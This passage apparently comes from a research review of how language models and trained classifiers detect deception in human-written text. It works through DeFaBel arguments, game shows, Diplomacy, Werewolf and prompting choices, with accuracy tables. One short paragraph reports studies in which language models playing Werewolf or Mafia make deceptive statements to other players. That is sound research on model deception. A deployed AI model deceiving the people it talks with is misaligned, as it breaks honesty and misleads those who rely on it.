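For the first of the three DeFaBel collections, participants argued for an assigned claim and reported afterwards whether they believed it. The collection has 1,031 German arguments, 62% of them deceptive. Asking afterwards is a weakness, because people who argue for a claim sometimes come to believe it, perhaps because acting against their own attitudes makes them uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance). The researchers would then label an argument honest even though its writer disbelieved the claim at the start.

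For the second German collection and the English one, the researchers therefore asked about beliefs first:

1. The participant sees five pairs of competing statements and picks the one statement they believe most strongly.
2. They confirm the choice and give their reasons, which should make them less likely to change their mind.
3. They write one argument for that statement and one for its counterpart, in random order.
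4. They rate their belief again.

These collections contain 484 arguments of each kind in German and 402 of each in English. To raise the stakes, the instructions said that the arguments would appear in a public forum and that convincing ones would earn a small bonus, though everyone eventually got it.

Some labels may still be wrong, because not all the pairs are opposites. One pair sets "There is a place on earth where it is always night" against "The sun never shines at the South Pole." Anyone who believes the second statement must accept the first, so their argument for the first would be sincere but labeled deceptive. A few such errors couldn't hide a strong signal, though. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, a detector with a true accuracy of 75% would still score 70%.

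### Cues that change from one dataset to the next

Velutharambath and colleagues measured about 60 features of each text, including its length, pronouns, emotional words and details of time and place. They calculated how strongly each feature correlated with honesty in DeFaBel and in four other English datasets. Two contain opinions. DecOp covers subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, and a cross-cultural collection covers abortion, the death penalty and a best friend. The third dataset contains people's plans for the coming week, and the fourth contains single sentences on any subject.

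In the table, a positive number means the feature is more common in honest texts. Bold marks correlations that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of features tested.

| Feature | DeFaBel, English | DecOp | Cross-cultural | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.09 | **0.25** | **0.22** | **0.11** | −0.02 |
| References to oneself | −0.03 | **0.15** | **0.17** | **0.09** | −0.04 |
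| Names of people | −0.03 | **−0.08** | 0.01 | **0.13** | 0.02 |
| Words about space | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.07 | **−0.10** | 0.01 |
| Negative sentiment | 0.04 | **−0.22** | −0.01 | 0.01 | **−0.04** |

None of the features was significant in any of the DeFaBel collections. In the other datasets, some were significant, but not in a consistent direction. The verifiability approach predicts that honest people mention more names, which they did when describing plans but not when giving opinions in DecOp. Reality monitoring predicts more words about space in honest texts, but liars used more of them when describing plans.

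Even the strongest correlation is of limited use by itself. If a feature follows bell curves of the same width for truths and lies, and half of the texts are lies, a judge who relies on that feature alone can reach at most

accuracy = Φ(r/√(1 − r²))

where r is the correlation and Φ is the same function as in the calculations for MU3D. The highest correlation in any of the datasets, 0.30 for the word "I" in DecOp, gives 62%. The highest in the English DeFaBel texts, 0.09, gives 54%.

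DeFaBel's lack of significant cues is partly due to its small size. With 804 English texts and so many features, a correlation had to reach about 0.12 to be significant, compared with 0.04 for the 7,168 single sentences. DeFaBel could therefore contain cues as weak as those in the single sentences, but its margins of error rule out any as strong as the best cues in DecOp.

The instructions may explain some of the difference. Honest writers in DecOp wrote more than deceptive ones, perhaps because people have more to say for an opinion they hold. DeFaBel asked everyone for 100 to 150 words and offered a bonus for being convincing, which would encourage deceptive writers to try as hard as honest ones. People also have more reason to write "I" when giving their opinion on abortion than when arguing about camels.

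### Accuracy on DeFaBel and similar datasets

Velutharambath and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on topics that were not in the training data. The simplest were classifiers trained on the measured features. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa for English and a similar model, GottBERT, for German, and prompted language models of different sizes. A model's name often includes its size. LLaMA 3.1 8B, for example, has about 8 billion weights. The table shows accuracy, using the second German collection for DeFaBel in German. The prompts with similar examples contained two honest and two deceptive texts close in meaning to the one being judged.

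| Method | DeFaBel, English | DeFaBel, German | DecOp | Cross-cultural | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on features | 50% | 53% | 74% | 59% | 62% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa or GottBERT | 53% | 55% | 78% | 62% | 70% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 47% | 55% | 51% | 51% | 55% | 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini, similar examples | 49% | 54% | 76% | 52% | 56% | 73% |
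| GPT-4o, similar examples | 53% | 58% | 58% | 52% | 59% | 71% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, similar examples | 49% | 56% | 74% | 53% | 59% | 71% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B, similar examples | 54% | 52% | 63% | 52% | 62% | 76% |

No method clearly beat guessing on DeFaBel. Guessing would usually score no more than 58% on the 150 English test arguments and 57% on the 192 German ones. GPT-4o scored 58% in German, just above that range, but the researchers tried more than 30 combinations of model and prompt, so one or two should exceed the range by luck. On the first German collection, where 57% of the test arguments were deceptive, fine-tuned GottBERT scored 57% by calling every argument deceptive.

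A shortage of training data probably doesn't explain the failure. RoBERTa was trained on 654 English arguments, more than twice as many texts as it had for MU3D, where it reached 68%.

The prompts included a simple instruction, a detailed one that listed signs of deception, and versions with four examples chosen at random, by similar features, or by similar meaning. The researchers also tried most of these with chain-of-thought reasoning. (For LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the scores reported with examples chosen by similar features match those without examples on every dataset, which looks like a copying error.) With the simple prompt, four models identified at most 15% of the deceptive English arguments and correctly classified at least 84% of the honest ones. Reasoning reversed Mistral's bias towards classifying arguments as honest, and it then recognised fewer than a tenth of the honest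 ones.

Mistral's explanations with the simple prompt suggest that it was judging the claims rather than the writers, even though the prompt put intention above factual accuracy. It called 72 honest English arguments deceptive, and for 44 of them the reason it gave was that the writer had misrepresented facts or science. Its judgments of fact were also unreliable. It accepted as honest both an argument that camels store water and an argument that they don't, and described each as accurate. Both verdicts were wrong by DeFaBel's standard, because neither writer believed their own argument.

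Factual knowledge probably did help with the single sentences. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o-mini caught only 27% of the lies among them, but 93% of the sentences it called lies were lies. This pattern would be expected from a model that calls a sentence a lie only when it recognises a false statement.

Larger models were not consistently better. LLaMA 3.3 70B beat its smaller relative by 5 points on the single sentences but did 11 points worse on DecOp, where GPT-4o also did 17 points worse than GPT-4o-mini. Most of the drop on DecOp came from truth bias. GPT-4o accepted 98% of the honest opinions and caught 18% of the deceptive ones. Under the signal-detection model, it would have been right about 72% of the time without that bias, compared with 78% for GPT-4o-mini. On DeFaBel, the differences between large and small models are small enough to be due to chance.

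### Essays on abortion, the death penalty and a best friend

GPT-4o did no better than guessing on the cross-cultural essays, with accuracy between 50% and 52% for all six prompts that Velutharambath and colleagues gave it. It accepted more than 90% of both the honest and the deceptive essays as honest.

The choice of test essays may be part of the reason. The researchers tested on a third of the essays and kept the training and test topics separate, so the test essays were probably all on one of the three subjects. RoBERTa was right about 70% of the time on held-back essays from the other two subjects, but only 62% of the time on the new one. The new subject seems to be harder in itself, because Mistral, which had no training on these essays, also fell from 60% to 49%. RoBERTa's drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it had learned the subjects instead of the signs of lying.

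### Other languages and cultures

Most of this research uses English datasets, which Loconte and colleagues found in 237 of the 289 reports they reviewed. This could matter because some cues to lying seem to depend on culture. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less than honest people did, while liars from collectivistic cultures used it more. A model trained on American lies could therefore misclassify Romanian ones.

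Scores on DeFaBel are close to chance in both German and English, so they can't show whether language affects lie detection. Papantoniou and colleagues ran a broader test of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on texts in five languages from six cultural settings, counting Spain and Mexico separately. Some models received no examples, some received one honest and one deceptive text, and others had been fine-tuned on English texts only. The table shows how much fine-tuning helped in each setting. In the table, "Opinions" includes descriptions of a friend, except in the Italian set.

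| Material | Texts | Lead of fine-tuned models over prompted ones | Best fine-tuned model | Best model with one pair of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American opinions | 600 | Large | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
| Dutch product reviews | 1,288 | Large | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
| Italian opinions | 2,495 | Smaller | LLaMA 3 8B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
| Spanish opinions (Spain) | 599 | Smaller | Phi-3 Medium | Gemma 2 9B |
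| Spanish opinions (Mexico) | 346 | Smaller | Gemma 2 9B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
| Romanian opinions | 864 | Smaller | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B |

Fine-tuned models did best in every setting, even though the lies they were fine-tuned on were all in English. When models were given no examples, Gemma 2 9B did best on five of the study's ten test sets.

The large lead in Dutch may have more to do with reviews than with the language, because the fine-tuning data included many hotel and book reviews. The Italian opinions are a better test of language. They come from DecOp, and although the models had trained on the English part of that dataset, fine-tuning helped less in Italian than in English. This suggests some of what the models learned doesn't carry over to another language, even when the task is the same.

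Spain and Mexico are the only settings that share a language but differ in culture, since Papantoniou and colleagues class Spain as individualistic and Mexico as collectivistic. But different teams collected the two datasets, so a difference between them could come from how they were collected. To separate culture from language, one team would need to collect data with the same instructions in several Spanish-speaking countries.

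Models specialised in Italian, Spanish or Romanian did worse than the general models. The Romanian model scored 50.2% without examples, and with two examples it gave a usable answer for only 53% of the texts. The Italian and Spanish models were both built on Mistral 7B, which also did poorly in English, so the specialised training may not be the cause.

In an earlier pilot, Papantoniou, Papadakos and Plexousakis gave ChatGPT 3.5 and a LLaMA chatbot 30 of the essays from Spain. When given one pair of examples, both chatbots beat a fine-tuned BERT model. The chatbots' explanations suggested that they were judging the arguments more than looking for cues to lying, much as Mistral did with the camels.

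The models also seem to associate lying with a single writing style. When Papantoniou and colleagues asked Gemma to write honest and deceptive texts as a native of each country, the deceptive ones tended to be vaguer and simpler, with no noticeable variation between cultures. In most of the human-written datasets, no feature differed even moderately between honest and deceptive texts.

A detector that treats simpler, less detailed accounts as a sign of lying could be unfair to people writing in a second language. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that these people give such accounts even when they are telling the truth.

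### Whether some lies leave no trace

Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that deception of the kind in DeFaBel may be undetectable from text. Most theories of cues to deception assume that lying is harder than telling the truth, makes people nervous, or leaves them without real memories to draw on. These assumptions may not hold for someone arguing against their own beliefs about camels. Honest and deceptive writers both have to find reasons, put them in order and sound confident, and neither has to describe personal experiences, so their arguments may read alike.

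The argument can be put more exactly. Suppose half of the texts are deceptive, and an ideal judge knows how likely every possible text is to come from an honest writer and from a deceptive one. The judge's best possible accuracy is

best accuracy = ½ + D/2

where D, the total variation distance, is the share of the honest distribution that doesn't overlap with the deceptive one. If the two are identical, D is 0 and nobody can beat 50%. A detector with a true accuracy of 60% shows that D is at least 0.2. But a detector that scores 50% doesn't show that D is 0, because a better detector might find something it missed.

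On MU3D, a classifier that used a small model's activations detected a signal that GPT-4o had almost entirely missed. The failure of prompted models on DeFaBel is therefore only weak evidence that its texts contain no trace of lying. The failure of fine-tuned models on DeFaBel is better evidence, because fine-tuned RoBERTa did detect a signal in MU3D.

The main objection is that DeFaBel's writers had almost nothing at stake and did not have to invent events. The researchers asked them to argue against their beliefs, so nobody would accuse or punish them for it. Velutharambath and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to lies with serious consequences or strong emotions.

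But higher stakes don't guarantee that lies can be detected. In the cheating interviews, models that saw only the students' answers couldn't tell false denials from true ones. The need to invent something may matter more. Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 70% accuracy on statements about people's plans for the coming week, where liars had to make up an activity. However, the models did even better on DecOp, where people lied about their opinions and didn't have to invent events. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that this result reflects regularities peculiar to that dataset.

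DeFaBel's later collections would allow a more sensitive test, because each participant wrote an honest and a deceptive argument on the same subject. The researchers had the models judge every text separately, but comparing the two arguments would cancel out much of the variation in how people write, as it did for the speakers in MU3D. If a classifier trained on a current model's activations still couldn't pick out the deceptive argument in each pair, the case that these lies leave no usable trace would be much stronger.

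## Game shows and strategy games

Conversations in games often contain clues to what the players believe, which the arguments in DeFaBel almost entirely lack. A judge can look for lies partly by checking whether a player's answer contradicts a document, something the player said earlier or the position on the board.

Honest players forget things, misspeak and change their plans, so a contradiction isn't proof of a lie. A careful liar may never contradict anything. A contradiction is stronger evidence of lying when honest players rarely produce one.

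### Three contestants and an affidavit

On the American television show *To Tell the Truth*, the host reads an affidavit (a signed statement) about someone, and three contestants all claim to be that person. Four judges question them and then vote separately. The two impostors can lie, but the real person has to answer truthfully. In the 1950s, each wrong vote earned the contestants $250 to share, so the real person also gained from misleading the judges.

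Hazra and Majumder (2023), in *To Tell The Truth*, turned 150 of these sessions into a dataset called T4TEXT. Language models received the affidavit, questions and answers, and had to pick the real person. The researchers swapped the contestants' numbers so that a model couldn't copy the result from the internet.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Hazra, 2024) prints part of a session about William D. Hackett, an army captain whose affidavit mentions more than 500 major ascents. The judges asked how high Mount Whitney is. Number Three said 20,000 feet, Number Two 14,400 and Number One 14,496. The true height is about 14,500 feet, so Number Three doesn't sound like a mountaineer. Number Two then called the steel spikes that hold climbers' ropes "Tetons", which are mountains in Wyoming, instead of "pitons". That would leave Number One as the real Hackett, but a speech-recognition program made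 the transcripts and could have mistranscribed the word. None of these answers contradicts the affidavit, which gives no heights, so the judge has to combine it with outside knowledge.

Hazra and Majumder had the models go through each conversation one exchange at a time, looking for four cues:

| Cue | What the prompt tells the model |
|---|---|
| Conflict with the affidavit | Points to an impostor |
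| Ambiguity (a random or unrelated answer) | Points to an impostor |
| Overconfidence | Points to an impostor |
| Half-truth | Points to the real person |

In one exchange, a contestant mentions Pennsylvania when the conversation is about Tennessee. The affidavit check may find nothing wrong, since a person can have ties to both states. The ambiguity check should flag the answer as unrelated to the question, which is evidence that the contestant is an impostor. But Hazra and Majumder accept that the answer may have been an oversight rather than an attempt to stall, so the flag should raise the odds only slightly.

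The show's rules forbid the real person to lie, but that person wants to mislead, so evasion is the obvious strategy. Half-truths on the show therefore suggest that the speaker is the real person. In other settings, the verifiability approach would treat the same evasiveness as a sign of lying.

### Ruling out an impostor

The table shows the main results, with models from 2023.

| Judge | Picked the real person | Real person in top two |
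|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Judges on the show | 41.3% | not available |
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 34.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought | 32.0% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4, four cues | 39.3% | 77.3% |
| BERT, trained on the other sessions | 35.3% | 71.3% |

Random guessing over 150 sessions would usually score between 26% and 41%, so no model clearly beat chance at picking the real person. The judges' 41.3% is better evidence of skill because it averages about 600 votes, but the judges could also see and hear the contestants. In one session they recognised a racing driver's Southern accent, which the transcript doesn't show.

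GPT-4's rankings were more informative than its first choices. With the four cues, it ranked the real person in its top two in 116 sessions, whereas guessing would usually do so in 89 to 111. Its first choice was correct in 59 sessions, about the same as the 58 expected from a coin toss between its top two. A search for contradictions would likely produce this pattern, because it can expose one impostor but can't separate two contestants who made no mistakes. However, this result was the best from more than a dozen set-ups, so luck may have contributed.

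Removing the half-truth cue lowered accuracy the most, from 39% to 32%, or by about ten sessions. GPT-4 can also use the cues to justify almost any choice. In a session about a vet, it correctly chose as the real vet a contestant who gave vague answers and couldn't answer a question about candling an egg, even though it described candling as basic veterinary practice. It counted the vagueness in the contestant's favour and treated a rival's detailed answers as a sign of lying, which is the opposite of what reality monitoring would predict.

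Most judges voted wrongly in many of the 59 sessions that Hazra and Majumder's model got right. Hazra and Majumder argue from this that the model did well on sessions where people did badly. But about 59% of all the judges' votes were wrong, so the same pattern would appear even if the model's successes were unrelated to the judges'. In Hazra's later experiment, participants were least accurate on the five transcripts where the AI had also done worst. This suggests that people and AI have trouble with the same transcripts, although five are too few to be conclusive.

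Hazra also reports a much higher accuracy of 56% on 132 transcripts, which is clearly above chance and compares with about 44% for the judges. The model got 74 answers right, 15 more than the earlier system got on all 150, so leaving out difficult sessions can't explain the improvement. The model or its instructions must have changed.

### Short clips from a British game show

*Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2023) introduced DOLOS, a collection of clips from a British comedy game show. A player reads out a statement about their own life from a card, and the opposing team asks questions and guesses whether it is true. The dataset labels all the player's answers as truthful or deceptive based on whether the statement is true, so even true details count as deceptive if the statement is false.

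DOLOS has 1,675 clips of 213 people. *SVC 2026* reports 899 clips in one class and 776 in the other, so always choosing the larger class would be right 54% of the time. *DecepBench* (Braverman, Maganti and colleagues, 2025) added transcripts and tested models on the words alone. Without examples, GPT-4 classified 72.1% of the clips correctly and Gemini 1.5 classified 75.3% correctly. A trained BERT model reached 66.8%, and a system that used picture, sound and words reached 85.3%.

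These scores are surprisingly high for prompted models. GPT-4o without examples scored only 67.6% on the courtroom clips, which are longer. The DOLOS clips last between 2 and 19 seconds, so most probably leave out the earlier answers that a judge would need to find a contradiction. The models may have remembered some rounds, since the show is on YouTube and reveals the answer at the end of each round.

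The text-only scores on DOLOS need independent replication before they can count as good evidence that text is enough. *DecepGPT* lists four specialised systems that scored between 56.5% and 68.1% on DOLOS using the video images, in most cases with sound. Braverman and colleagues don't say how they divided the clips between training and testing. They also report their own system's accuracy on fake hotel reviews as 89.2% in the results but 73% in the discussion of limitations.

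### Rare lies in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. In 2020, Peskov and colleagues published 17,289 messages from 12 games between people. The senders labelled their messages as honest or as lies, which is unusually direct evidence of intent. The recipients recorded whether they believed the messages.

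Fewer than 5% of the messages are lies, so calling every message honest would be about 95% accurate. *PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the F1 score averaged over both classes, on which calling every message honest scores 49%. The paper's seven small trained models scored between 39% and 60%, so some did no better than that.

The F1 score on lies alone also needs a baseline. If a share b of the messages are lies and a judge accuses a random share q, its precision is b and its recall is q, so

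F1 on lies = 2bq / (b + q)

This score is low when lies are rare. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports 9.3% for a random judge on 915 messages from one game. The players who received the messages scored 24.7%, and an older neural network trained on other games scored 31.8%. The paper's reported improvements imply that GPT-4 alone scored about 22% in 2023. Its score rose to about 30% when it commented on a list of suspected lies from the older GPT-3 and then used those comments to revise the list. GPT-4 was clearly better than the random judge, but the messages include only a few dozen lies, which is too few to show who was best.

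### Checking promises against the board

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using the state of a Diplomacy game to detect deception. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B was given the board, the message and a prediction of the sender's next moves, and classified the message as deceptive or not. The prediction came from CICERO, a Meta AI system that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do.

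The second method, CTRL-D, looks for offers that are too good to be true. A program extracts the proposal from the message, including the move r that the sender requests from the recipient and the move s that the sender promises. CICERO then estimates how well each player would do if they kept to the deal, or if they made other moves, r₀ and s₀. Writing R and S for the recipient's and sender's expected rewards, CTRL-D calculates three quantities:

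bait = R(r, s) − R(r₀, s)

switch = R(r, s) − R(r, s₀)

edge = S(r, s₀) − S(r₀, s₀)

The bait is what the recipient gains by accepting an honest offer. The switch is what the recipient loses if the sender breaks the promise, and the edge is what a treacherous sender gains if the recipient complies. A small trained classifier combines these three numbers with the wording of the message.

The table shows how the methods did on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies. Some counts are calculated from the reported rates.

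| | Llama 3.1 8B | CTRL-D | Never accusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies caught | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| Honest messages called lies | 412 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of accusations that are right | 9.5% | 95% | none made |
| F1 on lies | 16% | 38% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 94% | 92% |

CTRL-D has nearly the same accuracy as a rule that never flags any message as a lie, but it is far more useful. Llama flagged 45.5% of the messages as lies. Flagging that many at random would catch about 36 lies. Llama caught seven more, which could be due to chance.

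Llama misinterpreted the evidence it had. In one honest message, France promised to support another player's move. CICERO predicted that a French army in Munich would stay there, but Llama incorrectly treated this as an attack on Germany that contradicted the promise. A larger or more recent model may well interpret the board more accurately.

CTRL-D detects a player's incentive to betray more than it detects contradictions. Its one false accusation was against Germany, which could have gained by betraying Russia but kept its word. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 were lies such as false excuses or empty assurances of friendship, which contained no explicit proposal to evaluate. Even when people corrected the extracted proposals, it caught only 30% of the lies.

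CTRL-D's 95% precision is based on 20 accusations, so the true figure could be as low as about 75%. In a second test, on games that included both people and CICERO, it flagged 1.4% of messages, and reviewers who compared promises with actual moves agreed with 73% of those accusations.

### Werewolf, where most talk is neither true nor false

In Werewolf, players with secret roles argue about who the werewolves are and then vote. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,360 utterances by people playing a version of the game. An utterance counts as true or false according to what the speaker knew at the time. Guesses, questions and opinions, which make up most of the utterances, count as neutral.

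The models saw the earlier conversation but not the players' roles. The table shows some results for novices and more experienced players.

| Model | Overall accuracy, novices | F1 on lies, novices | F1 on lies, experienced players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 29.9% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 19.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.7% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.4% | 0% | 11.3% |
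| Llama 3 8B | 51.2% | 0% | 16.2% |

Qwen, a small Chinese model, had the highest overall accuracy on the novices but detected none of their lies. Kang and colleagues also report accuracy on just the utterances that were true or false. Llama scored highest on that measure, with 68.5%, but it also detected no lies, so it was correct only on true statements. GPT-5 mini scored 10.2%, mostly because it labeled checkable claims neutral.

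Earlier turns seem to help models decide whether a claim is checkable. When Kang and colleagues removed them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the novices' true and false statements fell from 39.4% to 13.4%. These percentages fit a set of 127 statements, which would mean a drop from 50 correct answers to 17. The model's overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, presumably because it answered "neutral" more often. The result shows that context made the model more willing to label statements true or false, but not that the model found contradictions. When the model kept notes on what each player had claimed and knew, it got about three more answers right.

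Other studies of these games test a different skill, because language models do the lying. In *WOLF* (2025), models playing werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns, and the other models' judgments were 52% accurate. To compare how well models and people deceive, *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a similar game, and guess which two players were the mafia. The study counts everything a mafia player says as a lie, including true remarks, so it measures how well a model identifies roles rather than false statements.

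## How the question is put: examples, reasoning and deception theories

In the meta-analysis by Loconte and colleagues, large language models did no better than older classifiers. This may be partly because the language models' accuracy depends on how researchers put the question. When Markowitz and Levine gave four models the same 200 hotel reviews without labelled examples, average accuracy ranged from 52% to 72%, depending on which theory of deception the prompt described. Other researchers have varied the examples in the prompt, or had the model reason before answering. Any of these changes can make a model better at telling lies from truths, or can just change how often it answers "deceptive".

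### Finding similar examples

To pick examples by similarity, a program first has to measure how close two statements are. It does this with a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns a statement into a vector, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. Statements with similar meanings get similar vectors. The selection then works as follows:

1. Encode every labelled statement and store the vectors.
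2. Encode the statement to be judged.
3. Calculate how similar its vector is to each stored one.
4. Put the closest statements in the prompt with their labels, followed by the statement to be judged.

Samaradiwakara and colleagues measured closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

This is 1 if the vectors a and b point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

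A balanced search takes equal numbers of the nearest truthful and deceptive statements. An unbalanced search takes the nearest statements whatever their labels, so the mix of labels can indicate the answer, as it did with the hotel reviews. Miah and colleagues report that switching to an unbalanced search on those reviews raised the F1 for fake reviews from about 67% to 73%.

They also report that similar examples raised GPT-4o's F1 by an average of 7.2 points over random ones on the trial clips, the statements about acquaintances and the hotel reviews. This average is somewhat inflated because it uses the better kind of search for each dataset. On the statements about acquaintances, F1 rose by 7 points but accuracy by only 2.5, so much of that gain came from verdicts being less skewed toward one answer.

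Velutharambath and colleagues tried examples similar in meaning and others similar in features such as length and pronoun use. Those similar in meaning clearly helped on only two of the seven datasets, the DecOp opinions and the single sentences. They take this as a sign that the models picked up regularities in those datasets, since they expect lying to affect a writer's style more than the subject matter. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the encoder vectors used to measure similarity in meaning can also reflect style.

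Closer examples aren't always better. When Samaradiwakara and colleagues used more varied examples on hotel reviews, GPT-4o's F1 fell from 72.1% to 66.9%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 59.2% to 67.7%.

Adding examples to the prompt can even make detection worse. In the same study, Samaradiwakara and colleagues found that four similar reviews lowered Gemma 2 9B's F1 on hotel reviews from 53.0% to 47.0%. Miah and colleagues, however, found that similar, balanced examples raised it from 48.5% to 60.0%. The two teams used different prompts and numbers of examples, and Samaradiwakara's team ran a compressed version of the model.

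### How many examples help

As Miah and colleagues raised the number of examples from two to ten, GPT-4o improved at first and then got worse. LLaMA 3.1 8B kept improving on the hotel reviews and the statements about acquaintances. Gemma improved on the hotel reviews, but on the other two datasets it got worse after a certain point. The researchers suggest that long prompts make the task harder. If the examples are chosen by similarity, a small dataset may also have too few good ones. Each trial clip can be matched with only about 90 others, so the tenth most similar may have little in common with it.

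Research on other tasks suggests that ten examples may be too few. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and 10 or 15 examples usually worked best, although Mistral did best with two or three on some datasets. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, gains on two-way decisions levelled off at about 16 to 32 examples. But in those tasks a careful reader can usually work out the right answer from the text, which often isn't possible with lies.

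Adding other information to the prompt had mixed effects. Miah and colleagues gave the models a list of gestures that annotators had seen in each trial clip, such as frowns, nods and hand movements. When the prompt also included random examples, the list raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.7% to 72.9%, a difference of one or two clips, but lowered LLaMA's from 68.9% to 63.0%. Without examples, the list made LLaMA label nearly every speaker deceptive.

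Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, usually made little difference. Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested temperatures from 0 to 1 on the trial clips, and Gemma's F1 with four similar examples stayed between 67% and 70%. LLaMA 3.1 8B's F1 with varied examples ranged more widely, from 54% to 65%.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chain-of-thought prompting often helps models with mathematics, and it might also help them detect lies. Miah and colleagues tested this by having two models write their reasons either before or after their verdict. The table shows accuracy with random examples in the prompt.

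| Model and material | Verdict only | Verdict, then reasons | Reasons, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, trial clips | 68.9% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, acquaintances | 51.7% | 56.5% | 52.1% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, hotel reviews | 59.6% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trial clips | 69.6% | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, acquaintances | 54.2% | 53.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotel reviews | 57.7% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

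Writing the reasons first lowered accuracy in five of the six comparisons with writing them afterwards. The largest drop was Gemma's on the trial clips, where it classified about 11 fewer clips correctly. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it classified about 89% of one class and 28% of the other correctly when it reasoned first, compared with 76% and 61% when it gave its verdict first. Under the signal-detection model used for MU3D, its unbiased accuracy would have fallen from about 69% to 63%, so the stronger bias towards one class explains a little under half of the drop.

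Asking a model to explain its verdict can change the verdict, even if the explanation comes afterwards. With random examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on hotel reviews fell from 68.4% to 64.2% when the prompt also asked for an explanation. The model gave its verdict before writing the explanation, so the likely cause is the change in the instructions.

Samaradiwakara and colleagues tested reasoning on more datasets. The table shows GPT-4o's weighted F1, where "direct" means that it answered without reasoning first.

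| Material | No examples, direct | No examples, reasoning | Similar examples, direct | Similar examples, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips (13) | 41.6% | 71.7% | 84.6% | 62.9% |
| Italian hearings | 40.5% | 46.7% | 66.2% | 64.2% |
| Hotel reviews | 59.6% | 49.6% | 72.1% | 46.0% |
| Cross-cultural essays | 54.0% | 51.3% | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Book reviews (25) | 55.9% | 54.6% | 87.8% | 53.4% |

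The rise from 41.6% to 71.7% on the trial clips mostly reflects a change in GPT-4o's bias, so it isn't strong evidence that reasoning helps. Nine of the 13 clips had one label and four had the other. Judging from the scores, GPT-4o chose the rarer label 11 times when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it chose the more common label 12 times and got ten clips right, only one more than if it had always chosen that label.

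Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, gave all 13 clips one label when it answered directly and all 13 the other label when it reasoned. This switch raised its score from 14.5% to 56.6%.

With similar examples in the prompt, reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 34 points on the book reviews and 26 on the hotel reviews, but by 2 points or less on the Italian hearings and the essays. Examples are most likely to offer a shortcut in the review datasets, such as matching a review to another about the same book. Perhaps GPT-4o used such matches when it answered immediately, but relied on general signs of lying when it had to write out reasons. If so, some of the lost accuracy had little to do with detecting lies. This can't be the full explanation if the examples for the Italian hearings often came from the same hearing as the text being judged, since those would offer a shortcut too.

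Samaradiwakara and colleagues conclude that detecting deception depends more on recognising patterns than on logical inference. They also write that reasoning consistently lowered scores on the hotel reviews, but in their results it raised Gemma's score from 53.0% to 63.3% when the prompt contained no examples. In tests by Miah and colleagues, Gemma also did better on hotel reviews when it reasoned first, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the model as well as the material.

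In tests by Velutharambath and colleagues, reasoning made small models more likely to call texts deceptive. One reasoning prompt produced an F1 of 73% on arguments from DeFaBel, far above the other scores, but mainly because the model called everything deceptive. If 57% of the texts are deceptive, calling them all deceptive gives an F1 on lies of 2 × 0.57 / 1.57, or 73%. GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B mostly didn't develop this bias and tended to call texts truthful whether or not they reasoned.

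All these models reasoned because a prompt told them to. There is less evidence about newer models that are trained to reason at length. o3 did well on hotel reviews, and GPT-5.6 Sol did well on pairs of statements about acquaintances, but neither test compared the model's results with reasoning on and off, so it is unclear how much the reasoning contributed. Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study also included newer models but doesn't state whether they used extended reasoning.

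### The reasons models give

Miah and colleagues searched the models' explanations for phrases such as "specific detail" and words such as "justify", and checked how often the verdicts in those cases were right. The numbers in brackets in the table show how many explanations cited each cue.

| Cue and material | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail, trial clips | 86% (29) | 76% (25) | 73% (26) |
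| Detail, acquaintances | 58% (52) | 75% (8) | 62% (21) |
| Detail, hotel reviews | 65% (1,091) | 69% (50) | 59% (80) |
| Vagueness, trial clips | 79% (14) | 64% (22) | 80% (20) |
| Vagueness, acquaintances | 31% (16) | 67% (9) | 100% (2) |
| Vagueness, hotel reviews | 63% (117) | 71% (24) | 78% (9) |
| Filler words, trial clips | 84% (25) | 83% (12) | 67% (3) |
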